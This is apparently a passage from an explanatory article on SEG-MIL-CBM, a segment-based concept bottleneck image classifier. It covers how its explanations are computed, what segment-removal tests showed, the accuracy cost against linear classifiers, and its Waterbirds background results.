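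The system first divides the picture with the help of three existing networks. CLIP, which compares pictures with text, selects likely concepts from a fixed list. GroundingDINO finds boxes for them, and Segment Anything turns the boxes into masks. The classifier then processes each segment separately. It computes a score $g_{i,y}$ for segment $i$ and label $y$, and an attention weight $\alpha_{i,y}$. For each label, the weights of all segments add up to 1. The total for label $y$ is

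$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y},$$

and the label with the highest total wins. The explanation shows the terms of this sum, leaving out a constant for each label that doesn't depend on the picture. It therefore needs no surrogate model, random samples or replacement for hidden regions.

A term in the sum is not the same as the effect of removing a segment, however. Take a picture with three segments and suppose the constant is zero:

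| Segment | Attention weight | Score for "waterbird" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Water | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 3.6, and the water contributes 0.6 of it. If the segmentation had missed the water, the other two weights would have to add up to 1. That would raise the bird's weight to 0.86 and the total to 4.3. So the water counts in favour of "waterbird" in the explanation, but including it lowers the total. Anyone who wants to know what would happen without a region still has to run the classifier without it.

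Eisenberg and colleagues tested a ranking of segments on 3,000 bird photographs from the CUB collection. They set the internal values of chosen segments to zero and recalculated everything, including the attention weights. Keeping only the top-ranked segment preserved the label in 90.5% of pictures, compared with 84.8% for the largest segment and 68.2% for a random one. Removing the top five changed the label in 22.2%, compared with 6.9% for five random ones. The ranking is clearly better than chance, but its advantage over choosing the largest segment is small. A single random segment was usually enough to preserve the label, so evidence for a bird's species is often available in several segments.

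The design costs some accuracy. The table compares it with a plain linear classifier on features from the same type of CLIP network.

| Collection | Linear classifier | SEG-MIL-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.2% | 78.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 55.1% | 51.2% |
| CUB (birds) | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 85.3% |

The loss is largest for scenes and birds, at almost four points. On Waterbirds, where most training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, an ordinary network averages 97.3% but reaches only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. SEG-MIL-CBM averages 85.7% and reaches 72.0% on its worst combination. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, is a better choice if accuracy on unusual backgrounds is the only goal. It averages 94.2% and reaches 92.9% on its worst combination, but doesn't provide an explanation.

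Separate segments also allow a direct test of the background. On 1,000 Waterbirds pictures, using only the foreground segments raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 70.5% to 78.1%, while average accuracy barely changed. So the complete classifier still used the background in a way that caused mistakes. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that any segmentation error, such as a mask that joins a bird to the water, also affects the classifier. The background can also influence the classifier indirectly, because CLIP selects the concepts from the whole picture, which affects the segments the classifier receives.

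The design determines which regions enter the final sum, but not which property of a region counts. SEG-MIL-CBM attaches concept names to each segment, and training encourages its internal concept values to agree with CLIP's. Leaving out this part of the training made no clear difference to accuracy on Waterbirds, so accuracy there doesn't depend on the values meaning what their names suggest. On the bird photographs, the named concepts matched the birds' recorded attributes only slightly better than concepts named by a simpler method (18.4 against 17.1 on a scale of 100, with 11.2 for random names). As with the two tiger classifiers, a segment labelled "striped" could still contribute because of its colour.
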